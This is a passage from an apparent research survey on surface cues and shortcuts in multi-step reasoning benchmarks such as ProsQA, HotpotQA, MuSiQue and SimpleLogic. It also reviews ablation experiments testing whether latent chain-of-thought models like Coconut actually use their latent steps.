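| Stella | zumpus: 2 children, 4 mentions | brimpus: 1 child, 3 mentions |
| zumpus | gorpus: 2 children, 4 mentions | grimpus: 0 children, 2 mentions |
| gorpus | rompus: 2 children, 4 mentions | shumpus: 0 children, 2 mentions |
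| rompus | yumpus: 2 children, 4 mentions | wumpus: 0 children, 2 mentions |
| yumpus | lorpus: 2 children, 4 mentions | lempus: 0 children, 2 mentions |

Every lorpus is floral, so "Stella is not floral" is false. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's example, about Max, has the same counts at its five forks. The pattern arises because the side branches are short. A category on the correct path has two children, one that continues the path and one that starts a side branch, whereas a category on a side branch has at most one child.

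Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that a model could use the rule instead of learning to search or to reason logically. They are clearly right about search, since a solver using the rule never has to look ahead or backtrack. It is less clear that they are right about logic, because the solver uses the counts only to choose which branch to follow. It still makes the same deductions as in the intended chain, from Stella to zumpus to gorpus and so on.

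A solver could also answer the two printed examples with a simpler rule that skips the chain. It could find the two statements about the property, discard the one whose category appears nowhere else in the question, and read the answer off the other. In the Stella question, the two statements are "Every lorpus is floral" and "Dumpuses are not floral". The second is the distractor, and dumpus appears nowhere else, whereas lorpus appears four times. In the Max question, the distractor is "Each yumpus is wooden", and yumpus appears nowhere else either. Two examples are too few to show that this rule works throughout PrOntoQA. If it does, Saparov and He's distractor only makes it slightly harder to look up the property.

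### Testing the cues by hand

Dilgren and Wiegreffe state the most-children rule only for PrOntoQA, but it also works on the Tom question. Terpus has four children and dumpus has none, so the solver goes to terpus. Among terpus's children, gerpus has two, fompus and brimpus have one each, and lorpus has none, so the solver goes to gerpus, then brimpus, then lempus. This is the longer of the valid routes, but it leads to the right answer.

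Counting mentions works less well in ProsQA. In PrOntoQA, each category on the path or its branches has one parent, so its mention count depends on how many children and properties it has. In ProsQA, the count is the sum of incoming and outgoing links, and the number of incoming links varies. Fompus, gerpus and brimpus each appear in three statements, and a solver that broke the tie by choosing fompus would reach yerpus, which is not one of the options.

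The same graph supports the question "Is Davis a scrompus or lempus?" The chain Davis → shumpus → rorpus → scrompus has three links, as Tom's does. Both options are leaves, and scrompus descends only from Davis and lempus only from Tom. The program could have produced this question if Davis had been node 0 and Tom node 1. The next table applies each cue to both questions.

| Cue | Tom: lempus or scrompus? | Davis: scrompus or lempus? |
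|---|---|---|
| Fewer incoming links, options | Tie, 1 each | Tie, 1 each |
| Fewer incoming links, first step | Tie, 1 each | Shumpus (1) over fompus (2): right |
| More outgoing links, first step | Terpus (4) over dumpus (0): right | Shumpus (5) over fompus (1): right |
| Most-children rule | Ends at lempus: right | Ends at timpus: no answer |
| Most-mentions rule | Three-way tie after terpus | Ends at timpus: no answer |
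| Shorter distance, ignoring direction | Lempus (3) over scrompus (6): right | Scrompus (3) over lempus (4): right |

The most-children rule fails for Davis at the last step. From rorpus, the solver can go to scrompus, which has no children, or to yimpus, which has one. The rule picks yimpus and then continues to boompus and timpus, so the solver misses the answer, scrompus. The rule is prone to this error in ProsQA because the correct option is always a leaf, and the rule prefers any sibling that has children. PrOntoQA avoids the problem because the category that has the property also has children.

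### How well the cues predict the answer

Two questions about one graph are too few to show how often a cue works across the dataset, and there appears to be no published figure for how well any single cue predicts ProsQA answers. The closest measurements, by Cheng and Zhang and by Jin and colleagues, are of how models respond to edited questions, not of the score a solver would get from a cue alone. Anyone with the released questions could calculate that score by counting links.

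The settings in the pseudocode allow a rough estimate of how many incoming links the wrong options have. If the count follows the Poisson distribution, excluding zero because every option has a parent, wrong options have about 1.9 incoming links on average, and 43% have exactly one.

Suppose each parent of a potential correct option has a 50% chance of being too close to the individual for the option to meet the minimum length. A node with *k* parents then meets the minimum with probability (1/2)^*k*, which lowers the average number of parents for correct options to about 1.4. Under these assumptions, a solver that chose the option with fewer incoming links, and guessed when they were tied, would be right about 64% of the time.

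This cue would work best if every right option had exactly one incoming link. Even then, the solver would have to guess in the 43% of cases where the wrong option also had exactly one, so its accuracy would be 1 − 0.43/2, or about 78%. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because the published graphs have more links than the pseudocode implies.

A model using this cue alone could therefore match a no-CoT model's 76.7%, but only if the cue is close to its maximum strength. It almost certainly could not match Coconut's 97.0%. If Coconut relies on surface cues, it must be combining this one with others or using a better one that nobody has yet identified.

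## Surface cues in other multi-step benchmarks

ProsQA is not unusual in containing cues. Researchers have found them in many other multi-step benchmarks, including some that people wrote by hand and some that draw on real facts. The cue depends largely on how the designers built the benchmark:

| Construction | Example | What gives the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages surround the relevant ones | HotpotQA | Only one passage mentions the right kind of thing |
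| A program samples logic problems at random | SimpleLogic | Problems with more rules are more often provable |
| The training target spells out a path in order | Path-star graphs | Each node of the path reveals the next |
| A program samples search graphs at random | Random directed graphs | Looking one or two links ahead is usually enough |
| Every line of a calculation uses the line before | Sequential arithmetic | The value needed is always in the same place |
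| Two well-known facts make one question | Two-hop factual questions | The names in the question and answer often appear together in training text |

### Weak distractors and answer types

HotpotQA contains about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. In its standard form, each question comes with two paragraphs that hold the necessary facts and eight distractors that a search program chose because they share words with the question. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. The solver is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects the bonobo, and from another that the bonobo used to be called the "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a solver can find the answer without using the information about the reserve.

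Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested how well a model could answer multi-hop questions without combining paragraphs. They had BERT, a 2018 language model, read each paragraph separately, and they took its answer from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain one. The model scored 67.1 F1 (a measure of word overlap with the right answer, out of 100), while the best competing system at the time scored 69.8. When they cut each question to about five words, starting from "what" or "who", the model still scored 52.1, which suggests that it often needed little more than the type of answer.

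People can also answer many of these questions without both relevant paragraphs. On 200 questions in which one entity links the two paragraphs, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 with one of the relevant ones missing. Min and colleagues sorted 100 such questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. Of the rest, better distractors could fix only the 35 whose existing distractors were too weak. In another 26, part of the question was enough to identify the answer. The remaining questions included 8 that required only one step and 4 with faulty answers.

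Even that repair was hard to achieve. For each question, Min and colleagues chose as distractors the eight paragraphs out of 50 that their trained model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's score fell to 46.8, but a new model trained with such distractors scored 60.1. Much of the fall therefore came from the first model's dependence on details of the old distractors, and the new model learned other ways to answer from a single paragraph. A designer who tests a repair only on the model used to develop it will overestimate how well the repair works.

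Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reached similar conclusions with a model that scores each sentence in isolation. The model found a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. They also tested WikiHop, a multiple-choice benchmark, without showing the model any passages. It chose the correct answer 59.7% of the time, not far below the 64.8% scored by the best system they list. For example, one WikiHop question asks for a man's employer, and only one of the options is an organization.

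In a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA, a model without the passages got 68.0%, and two models with them got 70.0% and 68.8%. The wrong options were drawn at random, which made it easy to eliminate options of the wrong type. ProsQA does not have this problem, because both of its options are invented category words. But it is also multiple choice, so a solver can compare the options instead of deriving an answer.

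### Whether a model connects the facts

These results show that a model can do well on HotpotQA without combining paragraphs, but not that models able to combine them fail to do so. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, designed a test that applies to any model. Suppose a question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. The test has three steps:

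1. Remove the first fact and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put that fact back, remove the second, and do the same.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers.

If the result is "India", the model has found the answer without being given the two facts together. Trivedi and colleagues call this *disconnected reasoning*. For each question, they attribute to disconnected reasoning the lower of the model's ordinary score and its score on this test.

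XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but disconnected reasoning, or answering without connecting the facts, accounted for all but 17.5 of those points. A much simpler, older network had about the same remainder, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it came from better disconnected reasoning.

The 17.5 points do not measure how often XLNet connected facts, because a model that can answer from one fact may still use both when it has them. Similarly, a model that can do without its latent steps may still use them. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that the test is unfair to a model that has already learned the missing fact. This is a bigger problem with current models, which have learned much of Wikipedia in pretraining.

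To fix this, they added versions of each question with a supporting fact missing. A model must identify these versions as lacking the necessary information, and it scores zero on a question unless it judges every version correctly. The best score they could get by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

The same group then built a new benchmark, *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), from existing one-step questions. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" combines three: where he died (Belfast), which part of the UK Belfast is in (Northern Ireland), and what currency Northern Ireland uses (the pound). Before joining two questions, the researchers deleted the first answer from the second question and discarded the pair if trained models could still answer what was left. Only 26.5% of the candidate second questions passed this test.

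The filter is important because adding steps to a benchmark can make shortcuts more attractive unless the designers also make the last step harder to answer alone. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes a chain of *k* steps with probability *p*^*k*. If it can answer the last step alone with probability *r*, skipping the other steps succeeds with probability *r*, however long the chain is. With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 4, the full chain succeeds about 66% of the time, so skipping is the better strategy whenever *r* is above that.

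With equal amounts of training data, a model limited to one paragraph scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. The best score from disconnected reasoning was 68.8 on HotpotQA and 37.8 on MuSiQue. But MuSiQue is also harder for models that read everything. The type of model that scored 37.8 with disconnected reasoning scored 47.3 when it had all the facts. On 2WikiMultihopQA, an earlier benchmark that combines facts using hand-written rules, the corresponding scores were 63.4 and 79.5. Disconnected reasoning scored lowest on MuSiQue, but it could still reach about 80% of the full score there, the same share as on 2WikiMultihopQA.

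A second version of MuSiQue pairs every question with an unanswerable variant. On this version, the best model scored 34.8 and the model that sees only one paragraph scored 2.3. The latter score is low partly because a model can hardly tell from one paragraph whether something is missing from the others.

The scores also depended heavily on how the questions were split between training and test data. The researchers let no single-step question, answer or supporting paragraph appear in both. With an ordinary random split, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1, and a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question scored 69.5. Removing the filter for connected steps raised the one-paragraph model's score only to 59.2.

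*ConRAG* (2026), on inferring multi-hop relations, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), on models that learn from answers they have composed themselves, both use MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable validation questions. These questions passed the filter but lack the unanswerable counterparts that give extra protection against shortcuts.

### Statistics that random sampling leaves behind

Problems generated by a program can avoid the unintended patterns of human writing and still contain surface cues. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied SimpleLogic, a set of artificial problems about a person called Alice. Each problem lists facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("If smart and cautious, sad") and asks whether another statement about her follows. The intended solution is to apply the rules repeatedly, up to six times in a row, until they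 prove the statement or yield no new conclusions.

The researchers first proved that BERT could represent this procedure by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem that needed up to ten steps. They then trained BERT in the usual way on problems sampled by two methods. One method picks facts and rules at random and computes the answer from them. The other first labels each statement true or false and then picks rules consistent with those labels. Either method can produce any problem in the set.

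A model trained on problems from the first method solved 95.5% of new six-step problems from that method, but only 57.3% of those from the second. A model trained on both still solved only 55.2% of six-step problems from a slightly changed version of the second method.

The number of rules is one cause. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer "true". In the first dataset, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules were provable, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. This cue follows from the logic, so it will appear in almost any sample unless the designers remove it.

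Zhang and colleagues removed the correlation between the number of rules and the answer by discarding problems until the answers were evenly split for each number of rules up to 80. The original model's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced problems, which shows that it had been relying partly on the number of rules. A model trained on balanced problems scored 68.1% on the second method's six-step problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model, but it was still far from having learned the general procedure.

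Balancing a benchmark on one feature leaves other features that still predict the answer. Among problems with the same number of rules, those with shorter rules are more likely to be provable, because a rule with one condition is easier to satisfy than a rule with three. Two features can also predict the answer together even when neither does alone, so a designer who balances each one separately can miss the shortcut.

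Combinations are expensive to balance. Suppose a share *p* of the problems with some combination of features are provable. To even out the answers, a designer has to discard provable problems until they match the unprovable ones, which leaves a fraction 2(1 − *p*) of the sample. Keeping the dataset the same size therefore takes 1/(2(1 − *p*)) times as many problems to begin with. Zhang and colleagues give this example:

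| Problems with | Share provable | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as large |
| and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

They conclude that removing all such features is infeasible. That is convincing for their method, which samples problems first and discards some afterwards, but a designer can also control features while building each problem. ProsQA does this to some extent. Its two options share one graph and exactly one is right, so the total number of statements cannot indicate which. Only features that differ between the options, or between the branches leading to them, can serve as cues. Balancing the options' incoming links would still leave the link counts at the first step as a possible cue.

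The same difficulty affects the 2026 deduction task described earlier, in which balancing one measure of search depth left another uneven.

### Training targets that give the answer away

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a cue that appears only in training and lowers the test score, whereas the cues in the benchmarks above raise it. Each path-star graph in the paper has a central start node with several separate chains, or arms, leading away from it. The model must write out the path from the start to the goal, which is at the end of one arm. Working backward from the goal makes the task easy, as it does in any tree.

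Language models are usually trained with teacher forcing, in which the model is given the correct answer so far and predicts the next token. After the first step along an arm, each node has only one outgoing link, so the model can find the node it was just given in the list of links and copy the node that link leads to. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary movements.

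The model needs to find the goal only when it chooses the arm. Once it has learned to copy, only the loss on that one token can train it to search, and a partly correct search does not reduce that loss. If the search takes *l* consecutive operations with |*C*| candidates for each, the model may have to try on the order of |*C*|^*l* combinations.

Transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, both learned 200,000 training examples perfectly but chose an arm at random on new graphs. With *d* arms, their accuracy was about 1/*d*, or 20% for five arms. To check that copying was responsible, the models were given a randomly chosen first node. On nearly all graphs, they followed that arm to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

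Two changes to the training helped. Models trained to write the path in reverse, from goal to start, could solve the task even when trained from scratch. The other change replaced the revealed part of the path with uninformative tokens, so that the models had nothing to copy. Most models then failed to learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the task and solved new examples.

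The revealed path is not part of the question, so it is not a surface cue as defined earlier. It might contribute to a low score on ProsQA, but it cannot explain a high one. Hao and colleagues' CoT model also trains on written chains, in which each sentence reveals where the next one starts. Copying is less effective on ProsQA because many nodes have several children, but the model may still learn the later steps more easily than the first.

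The result attracted attention partly because it seemed to show a basic limit of next-token prediction. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the task as a proposed counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) also treats the failure as a flaw of teacher forcing.

More recent results suggest that the limit is less fundamental. Huang and colleagues' deepest problems are essentially path-star graphs with two arms, and their model learned the difficult first step by training on gradually deeper problems. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search, which follows one branch at a time and backs out of dead ends. A model that writes out its dead ends does not need to identify the right arm before its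 first move. The proof assumes a fixed first layer and a specially designed curriculum.

### Search problems that are mostly shallow

Random graphs have another weakness, which is that they rarely require much search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, a model receives a directed graph, a start node and a goal, and must name the next node on a path to the goal. The researchers measure difficulty by lookahead, which they calculate as follows:

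*L* = min(|*P*|, max |*S*ᵢ|)

Here |*P*| is the length of the path to the goal, and the *S*ᵢ are the other paths from the start that do not overlap with it.

A long chain can have a small lookahead (*L*). In ProsQA's Tom question, the path to lempus has three links, but the only separate path from Tom is one link to dumpus, so *L* = 1. A solver only has to see that dumpus leads nowhere. In the Davis question, the wrong branch runs through fompus to yerpus, so *L* = 2. ProsQA's average chain length of 3.8 links is therefore a poor guide to how much planning the first step takes.

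In ordinary random graphs, *L* is usually 1 or 2, and larger values are exponentially rarer. A model that looks two links ahead and otherwise guesses would score well on a test set of such graphs. This is a borderline shortcut, since the model does follow links and fails only when the search has to go more than two links ahead.

To expose the problem, the researchers trained small six-layer transformers on 883 million examples and tested them separately at each lookahead. The model trained on ordinary random graphs had low accuracy even at lookaheads that occurred in its training data, such as 5. To fix this, the researchers built a "balanced" generator that makes every lookahead equally common and removes other heuristics. A model trained on its graphs was almost perfect on all the test sets, including the ordinary random graphs. When they limited training to lookaheads of up to 12, the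 model could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no larger ones.

They then examined how the balanced model worked by changing individual attention weights and seeing which ones affected the answer. For each node, the model tracks a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets. The distance covered can double with every layer, so three doublings would be enough for ProsQA's longest chains. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* derives the same doubling mathematically, but adds in its conclusion that large trained models seem to search only approximately, using heuristics.

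Search remained hard to learn on larger graphs, even with balanced data. At a fixed model size, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and neither larger models nor written search steps removed the difficulty. Huang and colleagues later succeeded with a curriculum, which shows that much deeper search can be learned, at least on graphs with a simple shape.

### Arithmetic with the steps in order

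The order of the statements can also be a cue. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch to answer questions such as "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b, c?" without writing out intermediate steps. All calculations are modulo 23. The intended solution is to compute *a*, then *b*, then *c*.

When every question listed its equations in the order of calculation, the model correctly answered 100% of questions with up to five steps, 99% with six and nearly 90% with seven, although it had trained on no more than five. Lin and colleagues showed that it was calculating step by step. They used *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another, and found that the result of each equation passed to the next at successively deeper layers. When they restricted attention to the current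 equation, which blocked access to the previous result, the model could no longer answer.

Because the equations were in a fixed order, the value the model needed was always in the equation just before, and it never had to find a variable by name. This made the reasoning easier to learn, which shows that a surface cue doesn't always replace reasoning.

Shuffling the equations removes this cue, but a model trained on shuffled equations learned a worse rule instead of learning to track variables. It added up the numbers, each with the sign in front of it. For the example above, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct. But if the middle equation is *b* = 3 − *a*, the signs of both numbers in *a* should flip, and the rule leaves them unchanged. It gives the same answer for 3 − *a* as for 3 + *a*, so it is a shortcut by the definition used here.

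On five-step questions with the equations in order, this model got 92% right when no variable was subtracted, 20% when one was and 4% when two were. Under Lin and colleagues' sampling rules, about 32% of five-step questions have no subtracted variable and 42% have one. At those rates, overall accuracy would be about 39%, close to the 43% they measured, and three quarters of the correct answers would come from questions on which the shortcut works. Subtraction by itself was not the obstacle, since the accuracy of the model trained on ordered equations declined only slightly on the same comparison.

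Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in large models of the time that had to answer immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 30% when two variables were subtracted. It scored higher on nine-step questions with no subtracted variables. This is consistent with the same shortcut, but they did not examine GPT-4o's internal calculations, and the model dates from 2024. ProsQA lists its statements in no helpful order, so a model cannot rely on their position. But the arithmetic result suggests that shuffling does not guarantee that a model learns the intended chain.

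### Facts that appear together in training text

When a question uses real facts, the cue may be in the model's pretraining data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended chain goes from Johansson to 1984 to the United States. But many documents mention both Johansson and the United States, so a model could associate the two without knowing when she was born. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

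Inspecting the benchmark alone cannot reveal this cue, because it depends on the models' training data. That data is mostly secret, so Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents as a stand-in and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. By their criteria, 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts. That figure does not measure how often models took the shortcuts.

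The filtered benchmark, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions. The evaluation covered 41 models and counted only cases in which a model knew both of the separate facts. The best models combined the facts over 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. Models did much better when they could write out the steps. The 80% figure rests on a small set, because the filter left only 166 questions that go through a country. About 96% of the questions go through a year, so an average over the whole benchmark would mostly measure how well models handle years.

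Newer models appear to have improved on this kind of question. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two-step questions, mentioned earlier, was on a set that includes questions with a number as the intermediate answer. The two question sets differ, so the scores are not directly comparable.

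## Removing or corrupting the intermediate steps

To learn whether a model uses the cues in a benchmark, researchers have to alter the model or the question. In *ablation*, they remove or corrupt part of the model's computation and see whether its answer changes. If Coconut finds its answers by searching in its latent steps, it should do much worse without those steps.

Researchers can train a comparison model without latent steps, or they can truncate, delete, overwrite or add heavy random noise to the latent steps of a trained model. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret after a harsher intervention, since the model may fail simply because its input is unlike anything in its training. It is easier to draw a conclusion when the score does not change, because this means the model did not need whatever the intervention destroyed.

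### The controls in the original paper

Hao and colleagues trained several comparison models. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on ProsQA and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

| Model | Written chains in training | Before the answer | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | None | Nothing | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Pause tokens, no schedule | None | Pause tokens | 75.9 | 16.4 |
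| Coconut, no schedule | None | Latent steps | 76.1 | 14.4 |
| CoT | Complete throughout | Written steps | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Coconut's schedule, no latent steps | Removed in stages | Nothing | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Pause-token control | Removed in stages | Pause tokens | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Coconut | Removed in stages | Latent steps | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| iCoT | Removed token by token | Nothing | 98.2 | 30.0 |

iCoT is an older method that deletes the written chain gradually, from the beginning, until only the answer is left. The version of Coconut with no latent steps deletes whole steps at the same stages as Coconut does, but puts nothing in their place.

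ProsQA scores fall into two groups, one at 77.5% or below and the other at 95.5% or above. All the models in the upper group, and none in the lower, were trained on written reasoning chains that were gradually removed. A model's group does not depend on whether it has latent steps. iCoT has none and gets the best score in the table, while Coconut trained without gradual removal has six and does no better than the no-CoT model.

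On ProsQA's 500 test questions, Coconut leads the pause-token control by two questions and the version with no latent steps by seven or eight. Hao and colleagues report a margin of about one percentage point either way for both controls. On PrOntoQA, the two controls scored 100.0% and 99.9%, and Coconut scored 99.8%.

Hao and colleagues write that computational capacity "may not be the bottleneck" in the two logic tasks, which suggests that GPT-2 can solve them without the additional computation that latent steps provide. This is hard to reconcile with their main explanation, that latent steps carry out a search. If a model with no latent steps reaches 95.5%, Coconut's 19.5-point lead over CoT is poor evidence for such a search.

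Some later work uses the headline comparison without these controls. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, take Coconut's 97.0% against CoT's 77.5% as a sign that latent reasoning is better at exploration. They model CoT as putting nearly all its probability on a single next step, and prove that the more certain it is, the further its distribution is from an even spread over the valid next steps. For Coconut, they prove that this distance stays below a fixed limit. Their copy of the results table includes Coconut without its schedule but leaves out iCoT, the pause-token models and the version with no latent steps. Their theorems may describe a real difference between the two methods, but that difference can't explain the rise from about 77% to above 95% on ProsQA, because models with no latent steps also score above 95%.

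### Stopping early

The controls are separate models, so they do not show whether a trained Coconut model uses its latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by inserting the marker that ends latent reasoning after zero to five steps instead of six, which forces the model to answer immediately.

For each question, they recorded the smallest number of latent steps at which the model's answer matched its full-run answer, and the smallest number from which the answer never changed again. Suppose a model answers "gerpus" with no latent steps, "boompus" with one, and "gerpus" with two or more. Its first match comes at zero steps and its stable match at two. Both measures compare the model's answers with its own full-run answer, so they also cover questions it gets wrong.

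For Coconut on GPT-2, both numbers were zero on every ProsQA question. For Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B, the average also rounds to zero, and the reported spread is what would result if one question needed one latent step. CODI on GPT-2 needed an average of 4.0% of its latent steps for a stable match. The average probability of the final answer stayed close to 1 however many latent steps the models had taken.

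The CoT model on GPT-2 needed 97.7% of its written steps before its answer settled, whereas Coconut did no worse with neither latent nor written steps. This contrast is less informative than it seems because a CoT model is not trained to answer from a partial chain. However, Coconut is not trained to answer without any steps either.

These results seem to conflict with an experiment in the original paper, in which Hao and colleagues also varied the number of latent steps from zero to six and found that accuracy rose with the number. But their model wrote out the rest of the chain after its latent steps, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe made theirs answer immediately. With fewer latent steps, Hao and colleagues' model had more sentences to write, and written chains on ProsQA often include links that are not in the question or end at the wrong category. Accuracy may therefore have risen because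 the model wrote less, not because it searched more.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe make a similar point about the original evidence for breadth-first search, which came from making Coconut continue in words after one or two latent steps. Coconut was trained to do this, so the result does not show that it needs the latent steps to answer. They allow that some kind of search might still happen when the latent steps are present, or while the model processes the question.

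### Removing every latent step

Two other groups deleted all the latent steps from models they had trained themselves. Aswal and colleagues found that Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA fell from 98.0% to 97.8%, a difference of one question. CODI stayed at 80.0%, and the pause-token control rose from 95.4% to 95.6% without its pause tokens.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the test on four fine-tuned models: GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The largest drop was 1.0 point, from 93.3% to 92.3%, in the smallest SmolLM2. GPT-2 stayed at 99.0% and the largest SmolLM2 at 100%. Instead of having the models write an answer, the researchers counted whichever of the two possible answers a model gave the higher probability, so a model could not lose points for garbled text.

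Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that latent steps may matter for a small subset of questions that the model can't settle from the question alone. In a separate count on the 500 test questions, they found 17 (3.4%) that the GPT-2 model answered correctly only with its latent steps. That share is larger than any of the overall drops, which they appear to have measured on the 300 validation questions. An overall score can also hide some changes, because questions that go from wrong to right cancel out questions that go from right to wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found no questions that their own GPT-2 model answered correctly only with latent steps, so the subset may depend on the training run.

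Deleting the latent steps lowers some models' accuracy on ProsQA. Cui and colleagues included CoLaR in their tests, a method that trains each latent step to match a compressed version of the written text. Without latent steps, CoLaR's accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. Small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA also lost much of their accuracy. The test can therefore detect reliance on latent steps, and some models can use them on this task, so the unchanged scores of the fine-tuned Coconut models are specific to those models.

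### One model with three ways to answer

If the latent steps are not responsible for Coconut's high score, its training probably is. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this with a single network that could answer at once, write out a chain first, or take latent steps first. Marker tokens after the question select the mode. The training objective adds the losses from the three modes with equal weight:

*L* = *L*(latent) + *L*(written) + *L*(immediate)

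All three modes share the same weights and training, so a difference between them should come from what the model does before it answers. The table compares the ProsQA accuracy, in percent, of the Coconut version on GPT-2 with that of models trained separately for each mode.

| Way of answering | Separate models | One model, three modes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 76.0 | 94.2 |
| After a written chain | 74.2 | 88.2 |
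| After latent steps | 98.0 | 94.2 |

The separate models reproduced the original gap, with latent steps 22 points ahead of immediate answers. The shared model had no gap, mostly because immediate answers improved by 18.2 points, although latent answers also got 3.8 points worse. With Llama, the shared model scored 99.8% in both modes, while a separate no-CoT model scored 87.8%. The CODI versions showed the same pattern, with the two modes never more than 0.4 points apart.

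Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that latent reasoning's advantage on these tasks probably comes from the training rather than the extra computation at test time. The experiment does not show which part of the training matters. The shared model was trained on written chains that were removed in stages, and it went through the questions 50 times, compared with 25 for the separate no-CoT model. Hao and colleagues' controls suggest that the gradual removal matters, since their CoT model was trained on complete chains throughout and stayed at 77.5%.

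But that CoT model also had to write its chain at test time, which seems to hurt accuracy on ProsQA. The shared model was 6 points less accurate when it wrote the chain than when it answered immediately. Some of the original gap between CoT and Coconut may therefore come from mistakes in writing the chain rather than an inability to find the answer.

Results on GSM8K show a weakness in the three-mode design. The shared model scored 22.4% with immediate answers and 22.1% with latent steps, but a separate Coconut model scored 33.1% and lost most of that accuracy when Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed the information in its latent steps. Training the three modes together seems to have kept the shared model from learning to use latent steps well. Equal scores in a shared model are not enough to show that an ordinary Coconut model has no use for its latent steps. That conclusion is safer on ProsQA,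 because deleting the steps from ordinary Coconut models gives the same result.

### Overwriting the steps

Deleting latent steps also changes the input format, since the answer directly follows the question. To preserve the format, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent step with the average latent step at that position, calculated over the validation questions. The average retains what the steps have in common, such as a signal that an answer is due, but contains no information about the particular graph. This makes a Coconut model similar to the pause-token control, since it uses the same vectors for every question.

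Accuracy on ProsQA did not change for Coconut on GPT-2 or Llama. For CODI, it rose by 0.2 points on GPT-2 and stayed the same on Llama. So the models did not need any information about the question that the latent steps may have held.

An average vector may still be unlike any latent step the model produces. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* avoids this by giving the model real latent steps from a different question. It fine-tuned four models on PrOntoQA and then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. With Llama 3 8B, Coconut's accuracy was 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after. When the same model reasoned in writing, swapping in another question's chain lowered its accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%.

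However, accuracy understates the effect of the swap. Llama 3 8B changed its answer on 17.9% of the questions, and the four models ranged from 7.8% to 23.1%. The changes mostly cancelled out, so the latent steps had some influence on the answers without making them more accurate. The test may also be unfavourable to Coconut, because the models learned their latent steps on chains of made-up categories, and there is little reason to expect such steps to help with questions about law or medicine.

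### Adding noise

Cui and colleagues used the harshest intervention. After the latent reasoning ended, they added random noise to the latent representation and then let the model answer. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in every coordinate. In a space with *d* dimensions, the typical length of such a noise vector is 100 × √*d*:

| Model | Dimensions | Typical length of the noise | Average length of a latent step | Ratio |
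|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 2,771 | 24.42 | 113 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 4,525 | 44.08 | 103 |

With the noise added, the original vector makes up less than 1% of the result's length, so the result points in an almost entirely random direction. Even so, Coconut on Llama scored 99.4% on ProsQA both with and without the noise. CODI fell from 100% to 99.6% on Llama and stayed at 80.8% on GPT-2.

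The paper does not make fully clear how many latent steps the noise corrupted. It refers to the embedding of "the latent token", in the singular, and its comparison with CoT added noise only to the last token before the answer. If the noise affected only the last latent step, the model still had access to the earlier ones. The deletion experiments avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that the model can do without all six latent steps.

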